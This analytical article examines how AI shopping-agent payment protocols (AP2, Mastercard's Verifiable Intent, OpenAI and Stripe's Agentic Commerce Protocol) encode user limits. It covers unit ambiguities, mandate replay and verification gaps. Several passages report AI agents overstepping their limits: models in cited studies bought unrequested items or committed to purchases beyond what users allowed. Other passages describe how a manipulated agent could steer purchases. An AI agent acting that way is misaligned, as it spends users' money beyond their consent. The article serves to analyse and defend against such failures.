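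A flow calculation matters when requirements overlap. Suppose one requirement accepts red or blue shoes, a second accepts only red, and the basket has one pair of each. Software that checks the requirements in order might assign the red pair to the first, leaving none for the second, and reject a valid basket. The flow calculation assigns the blue pair to the first requirement and the red pair to the second.

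AP2's wording is less exact than its algorithm. Suppose a user wants two pairs of shoes, each red or blue, and the agent writes this as one requirement with a quantity of two. A basket with one red pair and one blue pair gives a flow of two and passes. But according to the description of the acceptable products field, "one and only one" of the products must be present, which suggests that both pairs have to be the same colour. One merchant could reasonably accept the basket and another reject it.

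The check compares product identifiers and ignores titles. In the shoe purchase, the title in the open mandate is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", while the title in the checkout also includes the size. The purchase passes because the identifiers match. If the agent had chosen the identifier for a size 8, the title in the open mandate could have been the same, and a user who read only the title would have approved the wrong size.

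The merchant also controls what an identifier refers to. If the merchant reuses a product code for a new model with a thinner sole, the check still passes. The constraint also lists acceptable products without linking them to shops. If an order permits several merchants, `BAB1234` could pass the check as red shoes at one shop and as a red handbag at another.

### What does a limit of 100.50 permit?

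Replacing prose with numbers removes some ambiguity, but the software at both ends has to interpret the numbers the same way. AP2 defines the limits in `payment.amount_range` as integers in the currency's minor unit, which for dollars is the cent, but its example has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00. It defines the maximum in `payment.budget` as a "number" without giving a unit, and the example there is 1000.00.

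| Example | Read as dollars | Read as cents | Checked strictly against the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount range, 10.00 to 100.50 | $10.00 to $100.50 | $0.10 to $1.00 | Rejected, since 100.50 is not an integer |
| Budget, 1000.00 | $1,000.00 in total | $10.00 in total | Accepted, with the unit still unknown |

For single payments, cents is clearly the better reading. AP2 defines the payment amount in cents, with 27999 standing for $279.99, and the shoe purchase follows the same convention. The example of 100.50 is probably a mistake. The budget's unit is less clear. Its rule adds up payment amounts, which are in cents, and compares the sum with the maximum. This suggests that the maximum is in cents too, but then the example budget of 1000 is only $10, which wouldn't cover one pair of the $199 shoes. If the maximum is in dollars, the budget would cover five pairs, for $995.

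One of the two possible mistakes is far more costly than the other. If an agent writes 200 for a $200 limit in a field for cents, the limit becomes $2, so the purchase fails and the user finds out. But if the agent correctly writes 20000, and the wallet provider's software reads this as dollars and converts the payment to dollars before comparing, the limit becomes $20,000 and a payment of $1,990 passes. The signature is valid under either reading because it covers only the digits, not their unit.

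A copy of AP2's combined documentation from 25 August 2026 still had both examples. Fixing them only requires stating a unit for the budget and correcting the numbers. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing payment specifications that draw on AP2 and a similar proposal from Mastercard, and these are an obvious place to make the fix.

Some other rules leave similar gaps. `payment.agent_recurrence` passes if the maximum number of uses is at least the "current occurrences", but AP2 does not specify whether that count includes the payment under review. If the maximum is 12, a verifier that includes that payment allows 12 payments, and one that counts only earlier payments allows 13. The allowed-payee rule requires the payee to be on the list but doesn't define what counts as a match. A merchant's record must have an identifier, yet the payee in AP2's example has only a name and a website. A verifier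 that compares names could accept an impostor with the same name, and one that compares whole records could refuse the right merchant after it changes its web address.

### Replays and repeat purchases

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), which predates version 0.2, examines what happens when a valid mandate is used again. Such a replay can be accidental. An agent that gets no reply may retry the payment, or two copies of an agent may work on the same task. An attacker could also find a mandate in a system's logs and send it to a different merchant.

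The team, all from eBay, built a verifier with two checks beyond the signature and the expiry time. A context check compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with the incoming request. The other check keeps a register of one-time values and rejects any value it has already seen. In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks, while the full verifier stopped all of them and refused no legitimate requests. The register alone stopped repeated use in the same setting but missed mandates that attackers had moved to another setting, while the context check alone stopped the moved mandates but missed repeated use in the same setting.

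The 0% and 100% figures follow almost directly from the design, since the basic verifier could not detect replays, so they don't measure how often real shops would be fooled. The timing figures are more informative. At 10,000 transactions per second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, and most of that time was spent checking the signature, which a verifier has to do anyway.

The register took up about 12 megabytes at its peak. Lan and colleagues conclude that its size depends on peak traffic, not on the total number of past transactions, but their test lasted only ten seconds. At the tested rate, ten seconds of traffic produces 100,000 entries of about 120 bytes each. Storing every value for the 60 seconds they propose would take six times as much, or about 72 megabytes, which is still little for a payment company's server.

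Version 0.2 makes the first kind of protection mandatory. A closed payment mandate must identify its checkout and its payee, and a merchant must compare the digest in the checkout mandate with its latest checkout. A thief who finds a mandate in a log can't redirect it to another purchase, and can't sign a new one without the agent's key.

The shopping agent does have that key. Suppose it signs a closed payment mandate for one pair of shoes at $199 and then, after another checkout, signs a second one under the same open mandate. Each payment is below 20000 cents and each basket contains one permitted product, but the user has paid $398 for two pairs. A register of one-time values wouldn't help, because the second mandate has a new value. The wallet provider would have to record that the open mandate had already been used for a payment.

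AP2 addresses this with receipts. A receipt contains the digest of the closed mandate, the verifier's signature and the outcome, with an error code if the verifier refused. After presenting a closed mandate, the agent may not present another under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was refused. Wallet providers, card networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The shopping agent is therefore mainly responsible for avoiding overlaps, although AP2 elsewhere treats it as a potential attacker.

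The documentation even assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which would be the language model. That is probably a slip, because the documentation also requires receipts to be protected from the model and suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This would work if the company behind the agent built it properly, but the merchant and the bank can't easily tell whether it did. Aviv and colleagues instead make the verifiers responsible for accepting each closed mandate only once and for allowing repeat purchases under an open one only if its constraints permit them.

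Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. AP2 relies on constraints to limit the damage. The shoe mandate restricts the agent to one product, one shop and $200. A mandate that listed forty chairs at ten shops would leave far more room for a merchant's text to steer the agent towards a bad chair. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent turns the user's request into that list.

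## Turning a request into fields: two concert tickets near the stage

The concert-ticket request in AP2's first specification shows how many decisions go into drafting a mandate. The user wants two tickets near the stage for a concert in Las Vegas in July, for up to $1,000, bought from a particular seller as soon as they go on sale. The version 0.2 documentation still gives a shorter form of this request as a typical job for an agent whose user is away, but that version's constraints can express only part of the request.

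### The request, phrase by phrase

| What the user asks for | Where it goes in version 0.2 | What she hasn't decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | `quantity` in `checkout.line_items` | Whether the seats must be together |
| The Las Vegas show in July | Product identifiers in `checkout.line_items` | Which night, if there are several |
| This seller | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | Whether resale tickets on the seller's site count |
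| As soon as they go on sale | No constraint, only a late enough expiry time | How long the agent should keep trying |
| A budget of $1,000 | `payment.amount_range`, with a maximum of 100000 cents | Whether the budget includes fees |
| As close to the stage as possible | No field | How much a closer seat is worth to her |

The seller is easy to translate. The quantity is harder because AP2 places it inside a line-item requirement that must also list acceptable products by identifier, so the agent can't specify two tickets without specifying which ones. If the seller creates the identifiers only when sales open, the agent can't complete that requirement while the user is still there to approve it. If the agent leaves the requirement out, any basket from this seller for up to $1,000 would pass, including two tickets to a different concert.

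The ceiling applies to the whole payment, so setting it at 100000 cents means that fees count toward her budget. She probably meant that. But if she was thinking of two $500 tickets, the wallet provider will refuse the payment once the seller adds a $90 fee. If the seller lists the fee as a separate item, the basket also fails the line-item check, which allows only the two tickets.

Suppose the band plays on both Friday and Saturday. The agent could ask her which night she prefers, pick one itself or list tickets for both. If it lists both in a single requirement for two tickets, the line-item algorithm accepts any two of them, including one for each night, which is useless to a couple. Splitting this into two requirements for one ticket each doesn't help. Both would have to accept tickets for either night so that a Friday pair or a Saturday pair could pass, and a mixed pair would then pass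 too. The agent could obtain a separate mandate for each night, but then she would depend on it not to use both.

She also said "we'd like" to be near the stage, so the two people presumably want to sit together. A friend buying the tickets would hardly need to be told this, but there is no field for adjacent seats.

### Two carts that both pass

A constraint takes one offer and returns pass or fail, while "as close as possible" compares offers with each other. Suppose the agent doesn't know which seats will be left, so it lists every ticket type for the Friday show. With invented prices, it might find these two carts:

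| | Cart A | Cart B |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Floor, row 4, together | Upper level, row 22, resale, apart |
| Distance from the stage | 12 metres | 85 metres |
| Two tickets | $860 | $910 |
| Fees | $90 | $85 |
| Total | $950 | $995 |
| Mandate check | Passes | Passes |

The seats in Cart B are much farther from the stage, aren't together, and cost $45 more. But both carts contain two listed tickets from the permitted seller for less than $1,000, so the software has no basis for choosing between them.

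The user wants the offer closest to the stage among those that meet the mandate's conditions. The verifier receives only the offer the agent chose. Without the other qualifying offers, it can't check whether closer seats were on sale.

Even the complete set of fields wouldn't settle what she wants. Taken literally, her request makes any price below $1,000 equally acceptable, so the agent should buy row 4 for $998 even if row 5 costs $560. Most people would sit one row back to save $438.

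Some shopping software already records the distinction between requirements and preferences that the mandate lacks. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping, instructs its agent to track hard constraints, soft preferences, negotiable constraints and unresolved uncertainties separately. In *MACS* (2026), a shopping system, the merchant's agent enforces hard constraints and gradually relaxes lower-priority ones when necessary. An agent that turned such a record into an AP2 mandate could keep the hard constraints but would lose the order in which the user was willing to give up the others.

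### Three ways to record the preference

The agent could list only the seats it judges close enough, for example floor sections A to C. This needs no change to AP2 and would reject cart B, but it replaces a preference with a cut-off that the user may never have considered. If the floor sells out, the purchase fails even when good seats remain at the front of the lower level. The agent can also still buy the worst seats in the listed sections, because the order of the entries doesn't affect the check.

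A new constraint type could contain a scoring rule instead. Suppose the rule gives each offer the score

s(x) = d(x) + p(x) / 20,

where d(x) is the distance in metres, p(x) is the total price in dollars and a lower score is better. The user would then pay $20 to be one metre closer. Cart A scores 59.5 and cart B scores 134.75, so a maximum score of 80 would reject cart B. The rule also handles the choice between rows: if row 5 is a metre behind row 4, its $560 seats score 41, against 61.9 for the $998 seats.

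A maximum score still tests one offer at a time. To check that the agent bought the best offer, the verifier would need a signed list of everything on sale at that moment. The seller would have to produce this list while tickets were selling quickly, and could omit seats it preferred to sell elsewhere. The seller would also have to publish every seat's distance from an agreed point. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of merchants' websites, tests for a related problem, where an agent may be able to read a page but not find enough information there to decide whether an offer satisfies a buyer's mandate.

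The scoring rule also requires the user to say how much being a metre closer to the stage is worth to her, and a seller that evaluates the rule learns the answer. Until sellers support the new type, she may also have to come back to approve the purchase herself.

The remaining option is to include her own words in the signed mandate alongside the fields. AP2 allows mandate types to include further properties, so the seller could receive "as close to the main stage as possible", and a well-behaved seller's agent could use it to offer better seats. But ordinary software can't check whether the seats satisfy that phrase. Her full request also contains her budget, which the checkout mandate otherwise keeps from the seller, so her agent would have to hide or remove it.

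Text and fields can also contradict each other, for example when the text asks for Friday and the fields list Saturday tickets. AP2 has no rule for this because it doesn't define any such text. If the fields take priority, the check is predictable, but the agent's mistake goes uncorrected. If the text takes priority, someone has to interpret prose again, as in version 0.1, possibly a seller who wants to sell the Saturday tickets. Stopping to ask the user would be safer than either, but deterministic software can't reliably recognise the contradiction.

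*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a similar choice. The paper translates organisations' written rules into policies for the Policy Machine, software from the US standards agency NIST that decides who may access what. The Policy Machine's language can't express conditions such as "after registration closes". The ordinary export keeps these conditions as comments, which the software doesn't check, so a permission can allow more than the original rule. A stricter export leaves out conditional permissions, so the software denies access even when the condition is met.

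A mandate's designer has the same two options for "as close as possible". The designer can ignore the phrase and risk the purchase of cart B, or treat it as unmet, which blocks any purchase. It seems best to use the fields to determine whether the payment goes through, and to use the text to find mistakes in the fields before the user signs.

### Misreadings before anyone signs

Because the shopping agent drafts both mandates, it can misread the request before anyone signs. If it mistakenly lists only Saturday tickets, all the signatures and later checks can still succeed. The closest measurements of such mistakes come from access control, where models translate plain-language rules into formal permissions.

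*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 requirements with known correct policies in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. A policy counted as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as the known one. The model got 132 right (66%) when it wrote the policies directly and 178 right (89%) with the AutoCedar system. The system breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a person or a model approves each one. Software then calculates what the final policy must allow and must deny, and returns any failure to the model with a counterexample.

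Both methods received the correct vocabulary in that test. In a harder test, they had to invent the vocabulary from real requirements documents, and the team tried 316 access requests on the results. Direct generation could express 253 of the requests and decided 109 correctly. AutoCedar could express 270 and decided 268 correctly. On the largest set of documents, direct generation used generic categories that covered more requests but lost important distinctions. Similarly, an agent that recorded only "concert ticket" would cover every show but omit which night the buyer wanted.

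AutoCedar's targets include a floor, the set of requests a policy must allow, and a ceiling, the outer limit of what it may allow. A purchase mandate has only the ceiling. If the agent drafts the mandate too narrowly, for example by listing only the most expensive section, no check detects that the user would have accepted other seats.

Approving small pieces works only if the reviewer notices a bad one. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets band members download her new album. One draft gives each user a role called "band member", which would let a member of any band download the album. The correct version checks whether the user belongs to this album's band. No later step can detect the error, because every later check uses the vocabulary that the reviewer already approved.

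Habib and colleagues tested a way to find such errors by translating the rules back into English. In their system, a model fills in a fixed template for each of 714 sentences from four public datasets, and ordinary code converts the template into a policy. A separate model call then compares an English version of each rule with the source sentence. With the template, every output was valid in form, compared with 95.5% without it. Of the outputs produced with the template, 95.7% were faithful to their source sentences. The comparison and a few simple rule checks flagged 26 of the 31 unfaithful outputs. Reviewers would have to read about 75 flagged sentences to find those 26, and the other five errors would remain.

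Checking only the form would have found far fewer errors. In earlier work, the team planted errors in correct policies, and structural tests caught 9.2% of them. One kind of planted error gave access to a patient's whole record where the sentence allowed only an identifier. A mandate for the wrong night is the same kind of error, since all its fields are valid.

For the tickets, a back-translation might read, "Two tickets for Friday or Saturday, any seats, up to $1,000 including fees." Comparing this with her own words, she could easily see that her preference for seats near the stage is missing. A simpler check could search her request for phrases such as "if possible" and warn her when no field reflects them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses similar checks for phrases like "their own records", which a translation can drop. The back-translation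 should come from a fixed template, because a model's fluent explanation is weak evidence that the fields are right. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models could explain policies consistently yet fail to reconstruct equivalent ones.

None of these studies involved purchases, and their rates probably don't carry over, because company rules are meant to be complete and a shopper's request usually isn't. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's permissions with human labels on 60 records and found an exact match in 68.3%. Reviewers traced 10 of the 20 disagreements to the human labels, which raised the match rate to 85.0%.

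### What people approve

The user is the last person who can catch a bad draft, so her behavior at the approval screen matters. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to them. A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

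| Group | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model referred some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 31 who were asked about the lounge pass, 19 approved it, compared with 11 of the 34 people who had to decide on every action. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount. People in the group that decided on every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly 8 seconds each.

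Some participants may have read about the lounge pass and liked it, especially as the money was imaginary, so their approval doesn't prove that they failed to read. Yan also added people to the own-rules group after the random assignment, and the study can't show why that group approved more. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the checking was already done. Still, a signature from someone who behaves like these participants is poor evidence that the fields match the request.

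A mandate needs fewer approvals than 18 separate actions, but each approval covers more. The ticket buyer has to check the seller, the ticket types, the ceiling and the expiry time together, and notice that nothing mentions the stage. It would probably help to ask her about the night and the fees while the agent is drafting. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants wanted earlier checkpoints than a single confirmation at the end, and easily missed errors when they looked away from a running agent.

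Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), fifteen people played shoppers in 270 clothing and hotel cases and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. Most answers were "confirm first". The sixteen models tested often went further than people allowed, and committed to purchases even when their own output indicated that important product information was missing.

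The participants disagreed with each other, but each was fairly consistent. After 30 to 40 of a person's own answers, a simple learning method predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93. What it learned from someone's answers about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, so an agent would need new answers for concerts, and few people buy enough concert tickets to supply them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicted users' data permission choices with 66.9% accuracy when it had no history of the user's choices, and with 94.4% accuracy where it was highly confident. An agent could therefore ask only about the uncertain cases.

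AP2 has no "ask me first" constraint. The user can get a similar effect by approving a mandate for floor seats only and telling the agent to check with her about anything else. The restriction to floor seats is enforceable, but the instruction to ask is only part of the agent's prompt.

### Contracts can't list everything

Better drafting can reduce these gaps, but an argument from economics and law suggests that no draft will close them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that covers every action in every situation. In practice, people can't write one. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but the parties don't mean that the buyer must pay if the peas are rotten, or that the seller must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

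Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to the reward functions that define what AI systems pursue, and several of their reasons also apply to the tickets. The user may not think of a pillar that blocks the view. She could rank all two hundred sections of the arena, but it isn't worth her time. A good atmosphere matters to her, but no verifier can measure it. A seller that knows about the pillar may not bring it up, because doing so would lose the sale. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same case for language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

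Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and shared customs supply the missing terms, so a friend would buy adjacent seats without being told. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way, and a capable shopping agent may well infer that the couple want to sit together. The verifier can't make that inference because AP2 restricts it to deterministic checks. The user therefore relies on the agent for the unwritten terms, even though AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker.

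The reply is that an incomplete mandate is good enough if it limits the damage when the agent chooses badly. AP2 accepts that an agent may choose poorly and says that constraints keep the worst-case financial and logical effects "strictly bounded". This is a good answer for the gold sneakers, because their mandate leaves the agent almost no room for a bad decision.

The ticket mandate leaves much more room. Let v(x) be what an offer is worth to the user minus what she pays. The most that a bad choice among passing offers can cost her is

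max v(x) − min v(x), over all x in F.

Suppose the floor seats in cart A are worth $1,300 to her and the separate upper-level seats in cart B are worth $400. Cart A leaves her $350 better off and cart B $595 worse off, a difference of $945, almost her whole budget. If the mandate permits only floor seats, and the worst of them are worth $1,000 to her at a price of $995, the difference falls to $345. The narrower mandate protects her better but makes it more likely that she gets no tickets, and a payment ceiling does not compensate her for missing the concert.

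Economists also describe contracts that people leave incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. A mandate can work the same way if the user comes back to choose between real offers. This works for buying a chair that will still be in stock in the evening. If the concert sells out in ten minutes, the user has to decide before sales open whether she would rather have bad seats or none.

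## Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, compared with payment tokens that carry only limits

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent lets a signed mandate include both limits that software can check and wishes that it can't. If a user wants a blue tennis racket for up to $300, the mandate can include the colour and the price, but only the price limit can stop a purchase. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced the format on 5 March 2026. Mastercard developed it with Google to fit AP2 and also intends it to work with other payment protocols. The simpler Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, uses payment tokens that limit the merchant, the amount and the time but have no field for what the user asked for.

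### From the bank to the user to the agent

The overview of Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes a chain of up to three signed layers. The chain starts with a credential provider, such as the user's bank, and uses the SD-JWT format, which lets the holder hide fields from parties that don't need them.

| Layer | Who signs it | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
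| Card credential | The credential provider | Identity details such as an email address, the last four digits of the card number, the card network, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| User's mandate, user present | The user's device | The final checkout and payment | About 15 minutes |
| User's mandate, user absent | The user's device | Limits on the checkout and the payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
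| Agent's records, user absent only | The agent | The final payment and the final checkout, as two separate records | About 5 minutes |

Mastercard's example of a purchase with the user present is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". The user reviews the exact basket and price, her device signs them as a mandate, and the agent only forwards it. The mandate contains no agent key, so the agent can't use it to authorise anything else.

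The example for an absent user is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". That purchase runs as follows:

1. The user approves the limits. Her device signs a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, which are open mandates in AP2's terms. Both must name the same agent key.
2. The agent chooses a racket and balls and obtains a checkout from the merchant.
3. The agent signs a payment record for the card network and a checkout record for the merchant. Both contain the same digest of the checkout, as in AP2.
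4. The network and the merchant each check their part of the chain.

According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a paper on managing the financial risks of AI agents, these checks cover the signatures, the digests that link the layers, the expiry times, and whether the final values satisfy the limits the agent revealed. The network can't detect a wrong racket because it doesn't see the basket. The merchant doesn't need to see the $300 ceiling.

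AP2 allows the company behind the agent to sign for the user. In Verifiable Intent, the user's own device signs with a key that the credential provider has vouched for. The FIDO Alliance adds that the user must first complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint scan. A merchant therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent company's claim that the user approved, but it still has to trust that the bank linked the credential to the right person's phone.

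An absent user's mandate in Verifiable Intent lasts from one to 30 days, while the open mandates in AP2's shoe example expired after an hour. A long-lived mandate suits an agent that waits for a price to fall, but it also gives a manipulated agent more time to misuse it. The five-minute limit on the agent's own records doesn't help much, because the agent can sign new ones. If it bought a $250 racket every day for 30 days, each payment would be under $300, but the user would have spent $7,500. To prevent this, the mandate or its verifiers have to limit repeat use, which requires someone to keep count of the purchases.

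EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, proposed a way to keep that count on 1 September 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shared service where banks, merchants and other authorised parties could register a user's instructions and look them up before, during and after a purchase. If she allows $300 a month for groceries, each of four purchases might look acceptable, but the shared record would show that the fourth takes her over budget.

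### Fields that software enforces and fields that only inform

Mastercard's overview divides the contents of a mandate into two groups. Software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent buys. The product name, brand, colour and size are descriptive fields, which provide "informational context". Here is the racket order sorted this way, with some invented details:

| Field | Value in the mandate | Effect on the purchase |
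|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | $300 | Software refuses a higher charge |
| Merchant | Tennis Warehouse | Software refuses any other shop |
| Payee | Tennis Warehouse | Software refuses to pay anyone else |
| Product name | Tennis racket | Informs only |
| Brand | Northcourt | Informs only |
| Colour | Blue | Informs only |
| Size | Grip size 2 | Informs only |

The overview is less clear about line items, the list of products the agent may buy. It includes them among the limits that the user's signature covers but not among those that software enforces. If they work as they do in AP2, the merchant's software compares product identifiers. The agent could then list the identifier of the blue racket in grip size 2, and the merchant would refuse size 4. The user would also have to decide before she leaves how many balls "some" means.

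The overview lists three risks when an agent shops: overspending, using an unapproved merchant and choosing the wrong product. The enforced fields prevent the first two, but only the line items can stop the agent from buying the wrong product.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* describes Verifiable Intent as proof after the event, which helps resolve disputes but doesn't prevent bad purchases. This understates the protection for the amount and the merchant, which software checks before any money moves. The description is accurate for the grip size, since Verifiable Intent doesn't prevent a purchase in the wrong size.

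Descriptive fields still have some value, because a merchant's agent could use them to make a better offer and because they suit mild preferences. If the user prefers blue but would accept black, a descriptive colour field lets the agent buy a good black racket that an enforced one would block.

But the same group contains her grip size, which she can't compromise on. Neither field shows whether it is a wish or a requirement. She may also see "grip size 2" just below the $300 limit on the approval screen and assume that software enforces both. A careful wallet company would label the two groups differently.

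Someone could instead define a new constraint for grip size. But *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension, cites a rule like AP2's that requires software to reject an open mandate with an unknown type of constraint. Only merchants that supported the new type could then accept the order.

Even the list of constraint types seems unsettled. Mastercard's example program covers five, Borthwick and Msebenzi name seven, and the blog post *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* (Pico, 2026) lists eight. The draft may have grown, or the counting methods may differ. A merchant whose software supported only five types would have to reject mandates that used the others.

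Borthwick and Msebenzi want to add constraints on conditions outside the purchase, such as whether a stock exchange is open or a digital wallet has enough money. An independent party would observe the condition and sign a fresh statement about it, and the purchase would stop if the check failed. A mandate could then set conditions based on facts that the agent and the merchant can't be trusted to report. But every such purchase would involve another company, which somebody would have to pay.

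### What the specification leaves open

Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, promises a clear audit trail that lets everyone resolve a dispute "quickly and fairly". The specification provides the trail but puts dispute resolution out of scope, so it has no rule on who pays for a racket in the wrong size. It also excludes legal compliance, credential provider enrolment and key management, so other rules have to establish how the signing key got onto the user's device and who can use it.

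The chain also can't show that the purchase was what the user wanted. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for judging whether agents have done what people asked, points out that the agent's final record proves only that a checkout was completed.

When the user is present, the chain contains even less about her request, because her mandate holds only the final basket and payment. If she asked for grip size 2 but approved a basket with size 4, the signed record shows only size 4. When she is absent, the descriptive fields at least preserve the agent's version of her request.

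Pico says that section 9.2 of the specification has a place for an `agent_attestation`, a statement about the agent itself, and that a companion document acknowledges the format doesn't establish whether an agent behaves reliably. Pico's post promotes a product that would score agents' reliability, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize this gap. Still, an agent can respect every limit in a mandate and have a long record of poor purchases.

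### A token with limits and no request

The Agentic Commerce Protocol has one interface for running a checkout with a seller and another for obtaining a token to pay for it. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* and the documentation of the payment processor Worldpay describe the sequence:

1. The AI platform opens a checkout session with the merchant, which replies with a session identifier and the details of its payment processor.
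2. The platform sends the user's card details to the processor, along with a set of limits called an allowance.
3. The processor stores the details and returns a single-use token.
4. The platform sends the token to the merchant, which uses it to charge the card.

The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* has this allowance:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
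| `reason` | `one_time` | A single purchase |
| `max_amount` | 10000 | Up to $100 |
| `currency` | `usd` | US dollars |
| `checkout_session_id` | `cs_123` | One checkout session |
| `merchant_id` | `acme_corp` | One merchant |
| `expires_at` | 31 December 2025, 23:59:59 | The time when the token lapses |

Adyen, another processor, requires all six fields and defines the maximum in the currency's minor unit, which avoids confusion between dollars and cents in AP2's budget constraint. The request also includes fraud signals, such as a score for card testing, in which criminals make purchases to check whether stolen cards work. The request has no field for a product, a size or the user's own words.

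The session identifier is only a label for a basket in the merchant's records. If someone swapped the racket for another at the same price, `cs_123` could stay the same, but the digest in a Verifiable Intent record would no longer match.

The user doesn't sign the allowance either. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* requires the AI platform to attach an HMAC, a code that software computes from the message and a secret that both companies hold. The code shows Checkout.com that the request came from the platform and that nobody altered it on the way. Checkout.com can't use the code to prove either point to a court or a bank, because it holds the same secret and could have produced the code itself. The code also doesn't show what the user approved.

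One advantage of the token is that the platform can know the exact total before requesting it, so it can set the maximum at $241 for a $241 basket. An absent user's mandate might instead let the agent spend up to $300 over a month. The token is also of little use to a thief because it works once, at one merchant, for one session. Merchants keep their own processors, and OpenAI leaves them to handle refunds and chargebacks, in which the bank reverses a card payment. That makes the token easier to adopt than a system in which banks, phones, agents and shops all have to handle signed mandates.

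### The wrong racket under both designs

Suppose the user asks for a racket with grip size 2 and approves a mandate that states the size correctly. The agent then picks the wrong entry from a list of near-identical rackets and buys size 4 from Tennis Warehouse. The racket costs $229 and the balls $12.

Under Verifiable Intent, the purchase passes if the mandate gives the size only as a description, because the $241 total is below the ceiling and the shop is the right one. Anyone who later holds the whole chain can see that the user's mandate lists grip size 2 and, if the merchant's checkout includes sizes, that the agent bought size 4.

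With the payment token, the platform asks for an allowance of $241 for this shop and this session, and the charge goes through. The merchant's order lists size 4. The platform may still have the conversation in which the customer asked for size 2, but she didn't sign it, and the company whose agent made the mistake controls the log.

Other mistakes with the same order would turn out as follows:

| Mistake | Verifiable Intent, user absent | Agentic Commerce Protocol token |
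|---|---|---|
| Size 4, although the mandate lists the identifier for size 2 | The merchant refuses, if it enforces line items | The charge passes, because the token lists no products |
| A total of $323 | The network refuses, because the user signed a $300 limit | The processor refuses only if the platform set a lower maximum |
| An order from another shop | The merchant and the network refuse | The other shop can't use the token, but the platform can request a new one |

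The token limits what a merchant or a thief can do with the user's card. It limits the AI platform much less, because the platform writes the allowance and can write another. Verifiable Intent also constrains the agent, since only the user's device can sign a higher spending limit.

But a signed record can also make matters worse for her. If the agent writes "grip size 4" in the mandate and she approves it without noticing, Verifiable Intent won't block the purchase, and the mandate becomes evidence that she asked for size 4. The token would also allow the purchase, but she wouldn't have signed anything that contradicts her account of what she asked for.

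### Support and actual use by late 2026

By late 2026 many payment companies supported these designs, but there was little public evidence of people buying things with them. When Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, it published supportive statements from Adyen, Checkout.com, Fiserv, IBM, Worldpay and others, and promised to build the format into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by AI agents, "in the coming months". On 20 April 2026 the specification was still a version 0.1 draft. Its public code had 47 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 11 forks (copies that other developers can modify), which measure developers' interest rather than purchases.

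In a post that same month, Pico described Verifiable Intent as "live in production" and mentioned a first agent payment by Mastercard with the bank HSBC in Hong Kong. Pico didn't say there whether that payment used Verifiable Intent, so the post is weak evidence of adoption.

Similarly, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine for their August 2026 security study and had to build their own. Shops can also support agent purchases without AP2. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard from Google and Shopify, signed mandates are an optional extension. The protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the merchant to sign its terms and the agent's platform to supply mandates only after both sides have activated the extension.

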